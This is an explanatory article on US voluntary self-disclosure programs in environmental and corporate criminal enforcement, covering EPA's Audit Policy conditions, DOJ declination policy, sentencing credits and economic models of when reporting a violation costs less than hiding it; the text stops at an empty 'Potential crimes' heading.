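# Voluntary self-disclosure programs in environmental and corporate criminal enforcement

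## What self-disclosure programs are and how they arose

A self-disclosure program is a government authority's standing offer to reduce or waive penalties for companies that report their own violations before the authority learns of them, cooperate with the inquiry and repair the damage. In the United States, environmental regulators, criminal prosecutors and antitrust enforcers all make such offers, as do agencies that oversee exports, health care and aviation.

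Suppose a coatings factory's own auditors, going through old maintenance records, find that a storage tank leaked a chemical into the ground for two days last spring. Nobody told the regulator, and no inspector has asked. The plant manager can report the leak, or can fix the tank and keep quiet. Reporting it will bring an investigation, probably a penalty, and perhaps a lawsuit from the neighbors. Keeping quiet has no consequences for the company unless somebody else finds out, in which case it faces the full penalty.

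Self-disclosure programs aim to encourage companies to report their own violations by treating those that do more leniently. The company always has to do roughly the same things in return: report the violation, cooperate with the authority and remedy the problem. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the civil regulator of US financial markets, the remedy can include disciplining the people responsible, tightening internal controls and repaying harmed investors, according to *When the Inevitable Happens* (2017), a guide to self-reporting by the law firm WilmerHale. What the authority offers varies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancels the punitive part of a civil penalty for a company that meets all nine conditions of its Audit Policy. The Department of Justice commits to not prosecuting the company, barring certain aggravating circumstances.

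Three similar practices work differently from self-disclosure. The first is mandatory reporting. Self-disclosure in the strict sense is a report that the company had no prior legal duty to make. *Self-Reporting to the Authorities and Other Disclosure Obligations* (Warin, Chan and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies in the US typically have no formal obligation to tell enforcement authorities about potential wrongdoing. But many specific duties exist, and the factory may well fall under one. Federal law requires an immediate report of any unpermitted release of a hazardous substance. If the tank held such a substance, a manager who doesn't report the leak is breaking a reporting law in addition to any law broken by the leak itself.

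In practice, the programs do not always draw the line there. Under EPA's Audit Policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), only the discovery has to be voluntary. A company can earn a reduced penalty for a violation it found through its own audit, even if the law required a report once it knew, but not for one found by a legally required emissions monitor. So the factory could still qualify if it met the shorter legal deadline and the leak did no serious harm. Law360's *Navigating Self-Disclosures as a Regulated Financial Entity* raises a similar question for financial firms, asking how a disclosure can be truly voluntary when the firm already has to report suspicious transactions.

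Cooperation after discovery is also different from self-disclosure. Investigators already have a case, and the company helps them build it by handing over documents and making staff available. In return it receives cooperation credit, a reduction in penalty open even to companies that never came forward on their own. Authorities usually give a larger reduction for self-disclosure because it can bring them a case they would never have had, while cooperation saves them work on an existing one.

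A whistleblower is an employee who reports the violation without the company's authority. The company gets no credit for that report and may lose the chance to earn any, since EPA does not count a disclosure as independent if a whistleblower has already reported the violation to the government. The manager therefore has more reason to disclose promptly when more auditors and maintenance workers know about the tank.

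### Civil penalties, criminal charges and how cases end

Civil enforcement results in monetary penalties and orders to comply, without a conviction. EPA generally calculates a civil penalty by adding two parts. The economic benefit is what the violator saved or gained by not complying, for instance by delaying the purchase of a new tank. The gravity-based penalty reflects how serious the violation was. The Audit Policy reduces only the gravity-based part. EPA keeps the right to collect the economic benefit so that a company cannot profit from complying later than its competitors. The SEC, also a civil regulator, has a looser set of rewards. According to WilmerHale, it can close an investigation without action, lower or drop a penalty, or settle in its own administrative process instead of in federal court.

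Federal criminal law generally holds a company liable for the offenses its agents commit, so a company can be convicted for one supervisor's crime. EPA can recommend prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. EPA's promise not to recommend prosecution of a company that discloses a violation therefore has some value, but it does not bind prosecutors, who follow their own policy.

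The promise also does not cover individuals. EPA reserves the right to recommend charges against culpable employees, and the Justice Department presents corporate disclosure as a way to reach those people faster. If the factory manager deciding whether to disclose is the one who ignored the leak last spring, the best choice for the company may expose the manager to charges.

A company under criminal investigation can expect one of four outcomes short of a trial:

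- A declination: prosecutors decide not to charge a company that they could have charged. Under the Justice Department's current policy it comes without a fine and without a monitor (an outsider who oversees the company's conduct afterwards), as Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases* summarizes it.
- A non-prosecution agreement: a contract in which prosecutors bring no charge as long as the company pays and meets set conditions for a fixed term.
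- A deferred prosecution agreement: prosecutors file the charge in court but put it on hold, and drop it if the company keeps to the terms.
- A guilty plea, by the company or by one of its subsidiaries. This is a conviction.

Cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials, rarely go to trial (Maria, 2015, *We Found Potential FCPA Violations*). They end in settlements ranging from non-prosecution agreements to felony pleas. For a company facing such a case, much of the value of disclosing comes from getting a milder settlement.

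### Credit at sentencing

If the case ends in a conviction, the judge must consult the federal sentencing guidelines but need not follow them. The chapter on companies, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), assigns numerical values to self-reporting, cooperation and compliance programs.

The calculation starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the offense, or the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The company also receives a culpability score, which starts at 5 points. The score goes up if managers took part in or tolerated the crime, or if the company has a record of similar misconduct, violated a court order or obstructed justice. It goes down by 3 points for an effective compliance program, and by 5, 2 or 1 points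 depending on how the company responded to the offense. The score sets the lowest and highest multipliers for the base fine.

For a company with a base fine of $10 million and no aggravating factors, the arithmetic gives these ranges:

| What the company did | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Accepted responsibility only | 4 | $8 million to $16 million |
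| Cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 3 | $6 million to $12 million |
| Had an effective compliance program, no other credit | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Reported first, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |

Cooperating after discovery lowers the bottom of the fine range by 40%, while reporting first lowers it by 95%. To get the larger reduction, the company must report reasonably promptly after learning of the offense and before there is an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation. Whatever the fine, the judge adds any gain the company has not already given up through restitution or repairs.

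The discount is smaller for the most culpable companies. If the company has more than 5,000 employees and a senior executive condoned the crime, its score rises by 5 points to 10, and the fine range becomes $20 million to $40 million. Reporting first lowers the score to 5, which only halves the fine.

A company with an effective compliance program that cooperates after the government finds the offense loses 5 points in all, as many as one that reported first, so on paper it has no need to come forward. The guidelines close most of this gap by making a company forfeit the credit for its compliance program if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it.

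Hardly any company has received that credit. Watnik (2023), drawing on the Sentencing Commission's thirty-year review, reports that 10.4% of convicted organizations had some kind of compliance program, but only 11 of them, or 0.5% of offenders, got a lower score for it. The count leaves out companies whose programs helped persuade prosecutors not to charge them. Still, the sentencing record gives companies little reason to spend money on a compliance program.

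The coatings factory could not use the table because the guidelines' fine calculation does not apply to environmental crimes. Judges set fines for those crimes under general sentencing law. The guidelines still mattered to environmental enforcement as a model of a serious compliance program.

### From the 1986 auditing statement to the 2026 policy

The reward for coming forward was slight at first and became larger and more definite over forty years. EPA's *Environmental Auditing Policy Statement* (1986) defined an environmental audit as a "systematic, documented, periodic and objective review" of a facility's operations, encouraged companies to carry out such reviews, and assured them that the agency would not routinely ask for the results. Several hundred large firms already had auditing programs. When a commenter asked for incentives, EPA refused to promise fewer inspections or lighter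 enforcement, partly because it saw legal obstacles and partly because it thought a credible threat of enforcement was itself a good reason to audit. But staff could take a company's honest efforts into account case by case, particularly where the company promptly reported violations it had no duty to report.

Criminal law changed next. On July 1, 1991, the Justice Department set out the factors its prosecutors should weigh when an environmental violator had voluntarily disclosed a violation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's organizational guidelines (1991) took effect that November. In 1993 the department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes price-fixing, revised its leniency policy so that the first member of a cartel to confess could avoid prosecution.

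EPA gave up its 1986 position in December 1995, after an eighteen-month review. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) introduced fixed reductions in the gravity-based penalty, 100% for violations that a company found through systematic auditing and 75% for those it found in other ways. The agency argued that it had too few resources to bring everyone into compliance alone. It also cited a Price Waterhouse survey in which more than half of the corporate respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties. This is weak evidence, since the respondents stood to benefit from saying so. In the same survey, more than 90% of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did, which fits EPA's older view that enforcement drives auditing. The policy's promise on criminal enforcement changed little, because EPA said it had never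 recommended prosecuting a company over an audit finding disclosed before an investigation began.

The April 2000 revision kept this structure but extended the disclosure deadline from 10 to 21 days and made the policy easier to use for companies with many facilities and for new owners.

Outside antitrust, the Justice Department took longer to make an equally definite offer. On April 5, 2016, its Fraud Section announced a one-year pilot program to encourage companies to report themselves in foreign bribery cases, according to JD Supra's coverage at the time. The Criminal Division, which includes the Fraud Section, developed the approach over the following decade and revised it in May 2025. On March 10, 2026, the department published its first corporate enforcement policy for all of its criminal cases except antitrust. It replaced individual offices' policies, including one that federal prosecutors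 in Manhattan had issued only weeks earlier, according to Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026).

### More reports, or fewer violations

All of these programs invite two questions that are easy to run together. Do more violations get reported? And do fewer violations occur?

EPA's evaluation of its 1995 policy shows how participation can be treated as a measure of compliance. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. Of the users who answered a survey, 88% said they would use the policy again. The agency called these results very positive, and they are as a measure of participation, but they don't show whether violations of the air and water laws became less frequent.

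The number of reported violations can rise or fall without a matching change in the true number. If a program leads companies to audit more, reports will rise while the true number stays flat or falls. If lower penalties make companies less careful, reports could rise because there are more violations to report. A good audit program may also prevent violations, which then never appear in any count. One commenter on the 1986 statement had already pointed out that a company that audits thoroughly and reports everything can look worse than one that reports less than the law requires. EPA agreed and said it would warn its staff.

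Answering the second question therefore requires a measure of violations that does not depend on what companies choose to report, such as the results of unannounced inspections. It also requires a comparison with companies that did not disclose. That comparison can mislead, because companies that come forward may have been more careful all along. This selection effect would make their later record look good even if disclosing had changed nothing.

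## When reporting a violation costs less than hiding it

A company that has found its own violation compares a certain cost with a possible one. If the coatings factory reports its leak, it pays the reduced penalty and bears the collateral costs of reporting. These are losses that the authority cannot waive, such as investigation costs, private lawsuits and lost contracts. If the factory keeps quiet, it risks the full penalty and collateral costs as well. A company that cares only about money therefore reports when:

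reduced penalty + collateral costs of reporting < detection probability × (full penalty + collateral costs of discovery)

The detection probability is the chance that the authority would learn of the violation if the company said nothing. Suppose it is 20%, the full penalty is $10 million, and there are no collateral costs. Silence then costs $2 million on average. A 75% discount leaves a penalty of $2.5 million, so the company does better by keeping quiet. Only a discount above 80% brings the penalty under $2 million. In general, reporting costs less only if the discount exceeds the chance that the violation would have stayed hidden.

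Collateral costs move this threshold, as these variations on the same $10 million penalty show:

| Detection probability | Collateral costs of reporting | Collateral costs of discovery | Average cost of silence | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | $2.0 million | above 80% |
| 20% | $1 million | $3 million | $2.6 million | above 84% |
| 20% | $1 million | $8 million | $3.6 million | above 74% |
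| 20% | $3 million | $3 million | $2.6 million | no discount is enough |
| 40% | $3 million | $3 million | $5.2 million | above 78% |

A company that reports a violation is certain to incur collateral costs, while one that stays silent incurs them only if it is caught. That is why, in the second row, $1 million in collateral costs from reporting outweighs $3 million from discovery. The company in the third row would lose a large contract if it were caught, so it has more reason to report, and a 75% discount on the penalty is just enough to persuade it. In the fourth row, even waiving the whole penalty isn't enough, because reporting would still cost the company $3 million. The authority would have to raise the detection probability or the full penalty instead.

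The economic benefit, which EPA can collect even from companies that report, has a similar effect. If the factory saved $1 million by putting off a new tank, it is certain to repay that sum if it reports but has only a 20% chance of repaying it if it stays silent. The discount it needs therefore rises from 80% to 88%, assuming no other collateral costs.

The manager can also repair the tank and say nothing, which may make inspectors less likely to detect the violation. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, assumes that inspectors cannot detect a violation after its repair. Under that assumption, a lower penalty alone would never persuade a company to report a violation it had already fixed. In practice, a leak may leave contaminated soil, invoices and witnesses even after repair. A company may also be unable to fix some violations, such as a missing report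 to the regulator, without revealing them.

### A fine that keeps deterrence intact

An authority could attract more reports by waiving more penalties, but it also wants to deter violations. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out a fine that serves both purposes. In their model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act by comparing their gain with the fine they expect. The authority examines a random share of the population and fines the violators it finds. It also offers a smaller, certain fine to anyone who confesses.

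Their solution is to set the reporter's fine equal to the detection probability times the full fine, or slightly below it. In the example above, that is $2 million. Violators then have no reason to stay silent, and the policy deters the same people as before, since breaking the law still costs $2 million on average. The authority saves money because it no longer needs to examine those who confess.

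If 100 of 1,000 factories violate the law and each inspection costs $50,000, inspecting 20% of the factories without self-reporting takes 200 inspections and costs $10 million. With self-reporting, the 100 violators report and pay $2 million each, and the authority inspects 20% of the other 900 for $9 million. Fine revenue is $200 million on average in both cases. If the authority set the reporter's fine below $2 million, it could inspect less and still get the reports, but more factories would find it worthwhile to break the law.

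The remaining inspections find nothing, but the authority must continue them because the threat of inspection makes violators report. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare this standing inspection capacity to a peacetime military and argue that accounts of the savings tend to ignore its cost. Processing reports also costs money. In the example, each report saves an average of $10,000 in inspections, so the program saves money only if handling a case costs less than $12,500.

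The savings also depend on how the authority looks for violations. If it is searching for whoever polluted a river, one confession ends the search. If police watch a road for speeding, confessions save almost nothing, because the officers still have to watch everyone else.

In a 1993 article, Arun Malik independently modeled random pollution and also compared enforcement with and without self-reporting. Savings on monitoring are common to these early models. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) added the value of early repair. A company that hides a violation cleans up only if the authority catches it, while a company that reports always cleans up when the repair is worth its cost. If 100 tanks are leaking and worth repairing, and the detection probability is 20%, about 20 are repaired when companies stay silent and all 100 when they report. The program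 can therefore be worthwhile even if it saves nothing on inspections.

Innes also showed that the authority can inspect less often if it raises the penalty for companies that do not report. Raising the penalty has little downside in the model because everyone reports and nobody pays it. In a 2001 article, which Stafford summarizes, he added that violators spend less on avoiding detection when they can report themselves, so the authority needs less enforcement to deter them.

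### Why a full waiver can lead to more violations

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person commits a harmful act if the gain at least equals the fine for those who report themselves or the expected fine for staying silent, whichever is lower. If people who report themselves pay no fine, anyone who would gain from breaking the law can do so, confess and keep the gain.

The same effect can make companies careless about accidents. Suppose a $300,000 maintenance program would cut the chance of a leak from 30% to 10%. If a leak costs the factory $2 million, the program saves $400,000 on average and is worth buying. If the factory can report a leak and pay only $1 million, the program saves $200,000 on average, so the factory skips it. Both reports and leaks would increase. Stafford describes two models that allow for this outcome, one by Anthony Heyes from 1996 and one from a second 1999 article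 by Innes.

This objection is weaker because EPA collects the economic benefit of a violation. In Stafford's example, a facility that skips required sampling and then discloses still owes what it saved. But a facility that expects to disclose pays nothing extra for the harm, and it still profits if EPA underestimates the savings.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, object to full waivers for another reason. A company that escapes liability whenever it takes the required steps does not pay for the harm its employees cause, so it does more risky business than it should. They recommend high penalties with reductions for companies that monitor and report, but would leave substantial liability even for those that did everything required.

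Collateral costs weaken the case against generous discounts. If reporting costs $1 million in investigation fees and lawsuits, a company with a full waiver still pays $1 million for its violation. In the table's second row, an 84% discount makes reporting and silence cost the same, $2.6 million, so deterrence is unchanged. An authority that ignored the collateral costs and offered 80% would get no report. In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell judged that the usual mistake was to offer too little, with penalty reductions often modest even where most violators could expect to escape punishment.

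### Whether to look for violations at all

The example so far assumes that the factory knows about its leak, but the company could have chosen not to audit its maintenance records. An audit produces documents that inspectors can demand, and employees learn what it found. The audit can therefore make any violation that the company finds but doesn't fix more likely to be detected.

Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how the brewer Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that beer spilled during manufacturing was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the results, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered itself.

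Their model explains why companies investigate themselves too little. In one example, the probability of detection is 30% for a company that has investigated and 15% for one that has not. Suppose the harm is $3 million. A regulator that wants companies to repair what they find sets the fine at $10 million, so a company that has investigated expects to pay $3 million, the same as the harm. A company that has not investigated expects to pay only $1.5 million.

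If the repair costs $2 million, society gains from an audit that costs less than $1 million. But the company would have to pay for both the audit and the $2 million repair to avoid an expected fine of $1.5 million, so it doesn't audit. If the repair costs more than the harm, the audit's only effect is to double the company's expected fine.

Higher fines for companies that did not investigate would solve the problem in theory. With a $20 million fine for them and a $10 million fine for the others, both groups would expect to pay $3 million. But the regulator usually cannot tell how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose evidence it can observe:

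- **Disclosure.** The company pays $3 million if it discloses and $20 million if the regulator finds the violation first. A company that has looked and hides the result expects to pay $6 million, so it discloses. One that has not looked expects to pay $3 million, so an audit no longer raises its expected fine.
- **How the regulator found the violation.** In their example, regulators find revealing documents in 70% of the cases they detect at companies that investigated and in 20% at companies that did not. Fines of $4 million with such documents and $24 million without them make both groups expect to pay $3 million. (The article's text puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the arithmetic balances only at one and one-third.)
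- **What the company failed to fix.** The regulator adds a fine for any violation that the company would have found worth repairing had it looked. This punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes a company more for knowing about a harm and leaving it alone.

The disclosure proposal requires an 85% discount on the penalty. A company that already knows about its violation, and so has a 30% chance of being discovered, would report it for any discount above 70%. The discount has to be larger to make it safe for companies to look for violations they don't yet know about.

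The same difficulty arises when a company monitors its employees for crimes. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) analyzes a company that is liable for those crimes and can raise its own chance of punishment by finding them. Arlen's solution also makes the fine depend on how much the company monitored.

Disclosure is imperfect evidence of a thorough audit because companies choose what to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might report a minor violation in the hope that the regulator will then overlook its serious ones. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with several kinds of violation, the regulator counters this by continuing to examine some of the companies that report minor ones. Suppose the maximum penalty is $10 million, and a company that reports itself is fined $2 million for a serious violation or $1 million for a minor one.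 The regulator should examine 20% of companies that report nothing, about 11% of those that report a minor violation and none of those that report a serious one. A company that reports a serious violation as a minor one then expects to pay $2 million in total, the same as if it had told the truth.

### Fewer inspections as a reward

A regulator may also inspect companies less often after they disclose. EPA once told companies on its website that policing themselves could make formal investigations unnecessary. Stafford modeled how such a promise would affect compliance over time.

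In the model, the regulator sorts facilities into a group with good records and a target group that it inspects more often. Each facility decides whether to pay for pollution controls, and skipping them is a deliberate violation. It also decides whether to pay for an audit that would reveal an accidental spill. It can earn credit for disclosing the spill but not the missing controls. A facility enters the target group when an inspector finds a violation and can leave by passing an inspection or disclosing a spill.

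In Stafford's numerical illustration, the regulator inspects 5% of facilities with good records and 25% of target facilities each period. Passing an inspection gives a target facility a 20% chance of leaving the target group, while disclosing a spill gives it an 80% chance. The fine is 1,000 for missing controls, 10,000 for a spill the inspector finds and 100 for one the facility discloses.

Some target facilities respond by auditing and disclosing more, so they repair more spills, but some facilities with good records drop their pollution controls. With a 5% chance of inspection, going without controls costs them only 50 per period in expected fines. If the controls cost more than that, they were paying mainly to stay out of the target group, which they can now leave easily through disclosure.

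Some other target facilities that used to neither audit nor control their pollution start doing both, because a disclosure does not get a facility out of the target group if an inspector finds missing controls in the same period.

These changes in pollution control generally occur only within narrow ranges of cost, but many real facilities could fall within those ranges. Stafford had no data on how the costs are distributed, so she could not estimate the overall effect of EPA's policy. In her model, a higher fine for undisclosed spills can also lead to more audits but fewer disclosures, so a drop in disclosures does not necessarily mean the environment is worse off.

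### Divided companies, unknown odds and uncertain promises

The decision rule treats a company as one person, but a report that saves the coatings factory money may still expose its manager to charges. If that manager controls what the head office learns, the company never gets to compare the costs of reporting and hiding the violation. Arlen and Kraakman build their analysis on this conflict between a company and its employees. They add that a company may also struggle to convince employees that it will report them, because investigating and reporting cost money after the damage is done. Penalizing companies that fail to report makes their threat to do so believable.

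Pfaff and Sanchirico defend the simpler assumption for environmental audits because the people involved mostly describe the problem as a company finding out what is happening inside it. The assumption seems reasonable for a leak nobody noticed, but much less so for a bribe that a sales director arranged. Leniency for the employees would bring their interests closer to the company's. The economists Angelucci and Han observe that reporting programs for companies often protect the employees involved too, but programs for employees who report on their own are rare.

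The rule also depends on the company knowing its chance of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some violators underestimate it, that others do not know they have broken the law, and that some know their own chance is unusually low. A single discount therefore won't persuade all of them to report. Without collateral costs, an 80% discount attracts only companies that put their chance of discovery above 20%. Most reports would then come from the companies the authority was most likely to catch anyway.

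Steptoe, a law firm that defends companies in these cases, argued in 2026 that the odds of detection vary widely between areas of law. It considers detection nearly certain for fraud against the government, which the False Claims Act covers. It sees detection as historically much less likely for foreign bribery, with national security violations somewhere in between. These are the firm's judgments, not measured rates. Steptoe also says the Justice Department has an interest in exaggerating how much it detects, but the firm has its own interest because it sells advice on whether to disclose.

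Citing Stanford Law School's FCPA Clearinghouse, Steptoe reports that the average publicly disclosed foreign bribery investigation lasts about 39 months and costs nearly $1.6 million a month, or about $62 million before any penalty. A company might bear that cost whether it reported the violation or was caught, but avoid the whole penalty by reporting. In that case, with a $100 million penalty, reporting would cost less on average than hiding the violation only if the chance of detection were above 38%. With a $500 million penalty, the threshold would be 11%.

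These thresholds are probably too high for most companies. Publicly disclosed investigations are likely to be larger than average, and a company that keeps quiet still has to pay for some investigation if it wants to stop the bribery, so the comparison should include only the extra expense of reporting. But the $62 million excludes some losses that are hard to price. Steptoe notes that a company under export controls can lose its export privileges, and that one control failure can count as many violations because each prohibited transaction may be a separate offense.

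Finally, the authority's promise is certain in the models, but in practice prosecutors decide after a company reports whether it cooperated and repaired the damage well enough. In the table's second row, with a full waiver, reporting costs $1 million and silence costs $2.6 million. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that prosecutors will grant only half the discount, its expected penalty rises to $2 million and the total cost of reporting to $3 million, so it keeps quiet. A smaller but guaranteed discount would have worked better.

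Waiting for more certainty can also reduce the benefit of reporting. Steptoe expects artificial intelligence to make old misconduct easier to find in financial and trade records, so a silent company's chance of being caught may rise over time. Kaplow and Shavell's formula would give a company an 80% discount when the chance of discovery is 20%, but only a 30% discount once the authority's evidence has raised that chance to 70%.

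## The EPA Audit Policy's conditions, penalties and screening

EPA removes some of this uncertainty by publishing fixed discounts and nine conditions for earning them. Four of the conditions require a company that finds a violation to disclose it promptly, correct it and any harm, take steps to prevent a recurrence, and cooperate with the agency. The other five concern how the company found the violation and what kind of violation it is.

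### From discovery to the agency's reply

A company has 21 days to disclose a violation after discovering it. EPA counts from the day any executive, employee or outside agent of the facility has objectively reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Grounds are objectively reasonable if a prudent person with the same information would have suspected a violation, even if the employee did not. Contractors who work on the site can count as employees.

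The 21-day deadline could defeat the coatings factory's claim. Its auditors learned of the leak from old maintenance records, so somebody probably knew about it last spring. If that person had enough information for a prudent observer to suspect a violation, the deadline passed long before the audit. EPA accepts late disclosures only in exceptional cases, such as when complex circumstances kept a company from identifying the violation in time. EPA (2021) adds in its FAQ that a late report may still help a company show good faith if an enforcement case follows.

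Suppose instead that the records showed only a replaced valve and an unexplained drop in the tank's level, and that the auditors were the first to connect the two. Their finding starts the 21-day disclosure period. Each violation has its own period, so the company can't wait for the rest of the audit before disclosing this one. If the company runs identical tanks at a second factory, EPA expects it to infer that the second factory may have the same problem and to disclose both together. If the equipment differs, the company can audit the second factory first, and a separate 21-day period starts when that audit finds enough facts to suggest a violation.

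The company files through eDisclosure, an online portal. According to EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015), the agency built it because the number of disclosures had strained its ability to resolve them promptly. The company registers, describes the potential violation, and later certifies that it has corrected the problem and met the conditions. It can report that it "may have" broken the law without admitting a violation, and can withdraw the report if it turns out there was none. If it misses the certification deadline, the portal treats the disclosure as withdrawn and the company earns no credit through the portal, but EPA keeps a record of what it disclosed.

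EPA's response depends on the violation. Category 1 covers violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they hold, if the company meets every condition. A factory that forgot to file its yearly chemical inventory would normally fall into this category. The portal automatically issues a notice that the matter is closed without a civil penalty, provided the disclosure is accurate and complete. EPA staff spot-check the results. EPA chose these violations because it can easily confirm whether a company has filed a report, and because they made up about half of the disclosures it received. Category 1 excludes failures to report an actual chemical release and violations that saved the company a significant amount of money.

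The factory's leak falls into Category 2, which covers all disclosures outside Category 1. EPA acknowledges these disclosures with an automatic letter and decides whether the company qualifies for a lower penalty only if it later considers enforcement action. The factory may never hear from EPA again, in which case it would face no penalty but would have no decision to show a lender or buyer.

The deadlines differ for small businesses, which EPA defines as those with 100 or fewer employees:

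| Step, in days after discovery | Audit Policy | Small-business policy |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the violation | 21 | 21 |
| Correct it | 60 | 90 |
| Certify the correction, if the company disclosed on day 21 | 81 | 111 |
| Correct it after an automatic extension (Category 2 only) | 90 | 180 |
| Correct it after an extension with stated reasons (Category 2 only) | 180 | 360 |

The factory may need the longer periods, since correction includes cleaning up contaminated soil as well as repairing the tank. But the rules prevent a company from using disclosure to postpone a repair. For an extension in the last row, the portal only moves the certification date. It does not approve the extra time, and EPA may decide later that the company took too long. EPA can also order a correction in less than 60 days where that is feasible and necessary to protect health or the environment.

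The company must also agree in writing to prevent a recurrence, for example by improving its audits. Otherwise EPA could waive a penalty for a leak that happens again the next year. Under the cooperation condition, the company has to give EPA the information it needs to judge eligibility, and loses credit if it hides or destroys evidence. This prevents a company from claiming the discount while controlling what the agency learns.

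In 2015 EPA stopped presuming that it would withhold unresolved disclosures from people who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and said it generally expected to make disclosures public within a relatively short time. The agency thought this would deter few companies from disclosing, because a company whose violation is wholly in the past faces little risk of a citizen suit, in which private parties enforce environmental laws. That reasoning does not apply to lawsuits by neighbors over damage to their own land.

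### How the company found the violation

For a full waiver, the company must have discovered the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, rather than by chance. A compliance management system needs written procedures, people responsible for them at each facility, regular checks, training, incentives and discipline for staff, and a way to correct problems. Employees must be able to report violations without fear of retaliation. A company that relies on such a system must document how it meets these criteria and how it found the violation, and EPA may require it to publish a description of the system.

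A company that already audits can meet the condition fairly easily. It need not tell EPA about an audit in advance, and an existing owner has no deadline for finishing one. The factory's review of its maintenance records would qualify if it was part of a documented, periodic audit, but probably not if a new manager happened to open an old file.

The second condition, voluntary discovery, excludes violations found through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already required. It keeps EPA from rewarding companies for doing what they must do anyway. The condition rules out violations found by required emissions monitors, through the water discharge sampling that a permit prescribes, or in an audit that a settlement required. A settlement audit can still qualify if it was part of a comprehensive environmental management system. EPA made that exception so that companies would not refuse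 to adopt such systems in settlements.

The exclusion goes further for large sources of air pollution. Facilities with an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act must certify their compliance at least once a year, and permit applicants must review every requirement that applies to them. EPA therefore generally treats violations found during this work as involuntary discoveries. It may make an exception for a violation that the company found and disclosed well before the application process prompted it to look. The Audit Policy thus offers less to facilities that the law requires to monitor their own pollution closely, which may partly explain why so many disclosures concern chemical reports.

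Discovery must also be independent, so that a company cannot wait to disclose until it sees an enforcement case coming. An inspection, an investigation or a request for information at the facility normally ends the company's eligibility. So does a citizens' group's notice that it intends to sue, or a complaint from a third party. EPA counts an informal letter as a complaint, so the factory could lose its credit because of a letter about a smell of solvent while its manager was still drafting the disclosure, even if the 21-day deadline had not passed.

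EPA has softened the condition in three ways. It may still grant credit if the company did not know about a civil investigation and disclosed in good faith, but this exception does not extend to criminal investigations. An inspection at one factory does not automatically disqualify disclosures from the company's other factories. Otherwise, a company with fifty plants could seldom use the policy, because one of them would almost always be under inspection. Finally, a suggestion from EPA that a company should audit does not necessarily disqualify it, unless the agency was about to find the violations itself.

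### Repeat violations and serious harm

A company gets no credit if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same facility within the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities within the past five years. The three years run from the date when the government or a third party notified the company of the earlier violation, which may be long after it occurred. This condition is meant to stop companies from routinely relying on waivers.

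A violation also counts as a previous one if the company disclosed it and received a reduced penalty. If the factory gets a waiver for this leak and its auditors find a similar one two years later, it can't use the policy for the second leak. It would have to report that leak and face close to the full penalty, or keep quiet. This gives companies that keep auditing after their first report less reason to disclose what they find, even if they are just being thorough.

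The eighth condition excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to people or the environment, so a company cannot escape punishment for the worst outcomes by reporting them. A leak does not automatically disqualify a company. EPA explains that many releases do no serious harm, and by April 2000 it had never denied credit on either ground. The condition also excludes violations of a court order or settlement, because a company would have little reason to honor a settlement if it could break the terms without a penalty.

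Under the harm exclusion, a company cannot count on a fixed penalty reduction for reporting a leak that is heading for a drinking-water well, even though early notice is more valuable there than in almost any other case, as Innes's argument about prompt cleanup implies. EPA may still reduce the penalty for good faith under its other penalty policies, but the company cannot work out the amount beforehand. EPA had not enforced the exclusion in the policy's first years, which probably reassured lawyers who knew this, but the written rule remained in place.

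### What disclosure saves

Suppose that EPA would set the gravity-based penalty for a violation at $200,000, and that the company saved $50,000 by not complying. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Gravity-based penalty | Economic benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA finds the violation | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| The company discloses and meets all nine conditions | $0 | up to $50,000 | at most $50,000 |
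| The company discloses and lacks only systematic discovery | $50,000 | up to $50,000 | at most $100,000 |

The totals for disclosure are upper limits because EPA may waive the economic benefit where the amount is insignificant. A company that fails any of the other eight conditions has no claim to a fixed reduction and could owe the whole $250,000.

Ignoring collateral costs, the previous section's decision rule implies that a company meeting every condition does better by disclosing if its chance of being caught exceeds 20%. The threshold is 40% if it meets every condition except systematic discovery. If reporting and being caught would each add $30,000 in legal and investigation costs, the thresholds rise to about 29% and 46%. The audit program saves the company up to $50,000 on this violation, in addition to any benefit from finding the leak early.

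The discount depends heavily on how the penalty divides between the gravity-based part and the economic benefit of the violation. If the gravity-based part were $50,000 and the economic benefit $200,000, a company that met all nine conditions could still owe $200,000 of the $250,000. Disclosing would lower its expected penalty only if its chance of being caught were above 80%. The policy therefore offers a large discount for violations that saved little money, such as a forgotten report. A company that put off buying expensive pollution controls has much less reason to come forward, unless EPA decides not to collect what the company saved.

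### Potential crimes

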